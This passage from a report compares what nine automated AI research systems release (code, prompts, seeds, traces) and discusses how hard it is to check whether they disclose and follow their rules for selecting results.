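The fourth row matters most for the flaws that are hardest to catch, but it probably overstates what is available. A seed lets someone repeat a run, but it doesn't show how many other runs there were. At least one of the nine systems, ResearchAgent, releases seeds without traces, so at most eight release a record of what happened.

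The systems in this comparison also differ in what they release. The first AI Scientist comes with code, prompts, seeds and traces. The AI Scientist-v2 comes with all of these except the seeds, and Jr. AI Scientist comes with only code. A release may include the system's software but not the files behind a particular paper. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs.

Two thirds of the makers disclose how their systems select results. This figure is less reliable than the one for code, because in the sample that two people labelled, they agreed on 60% of the selection labels, compared with 90% for released artifacts. A stated selection rule is also another claim to check, and a checker needs the scores of all the runs, including those left out of the paper, to tell whether the system followed it.
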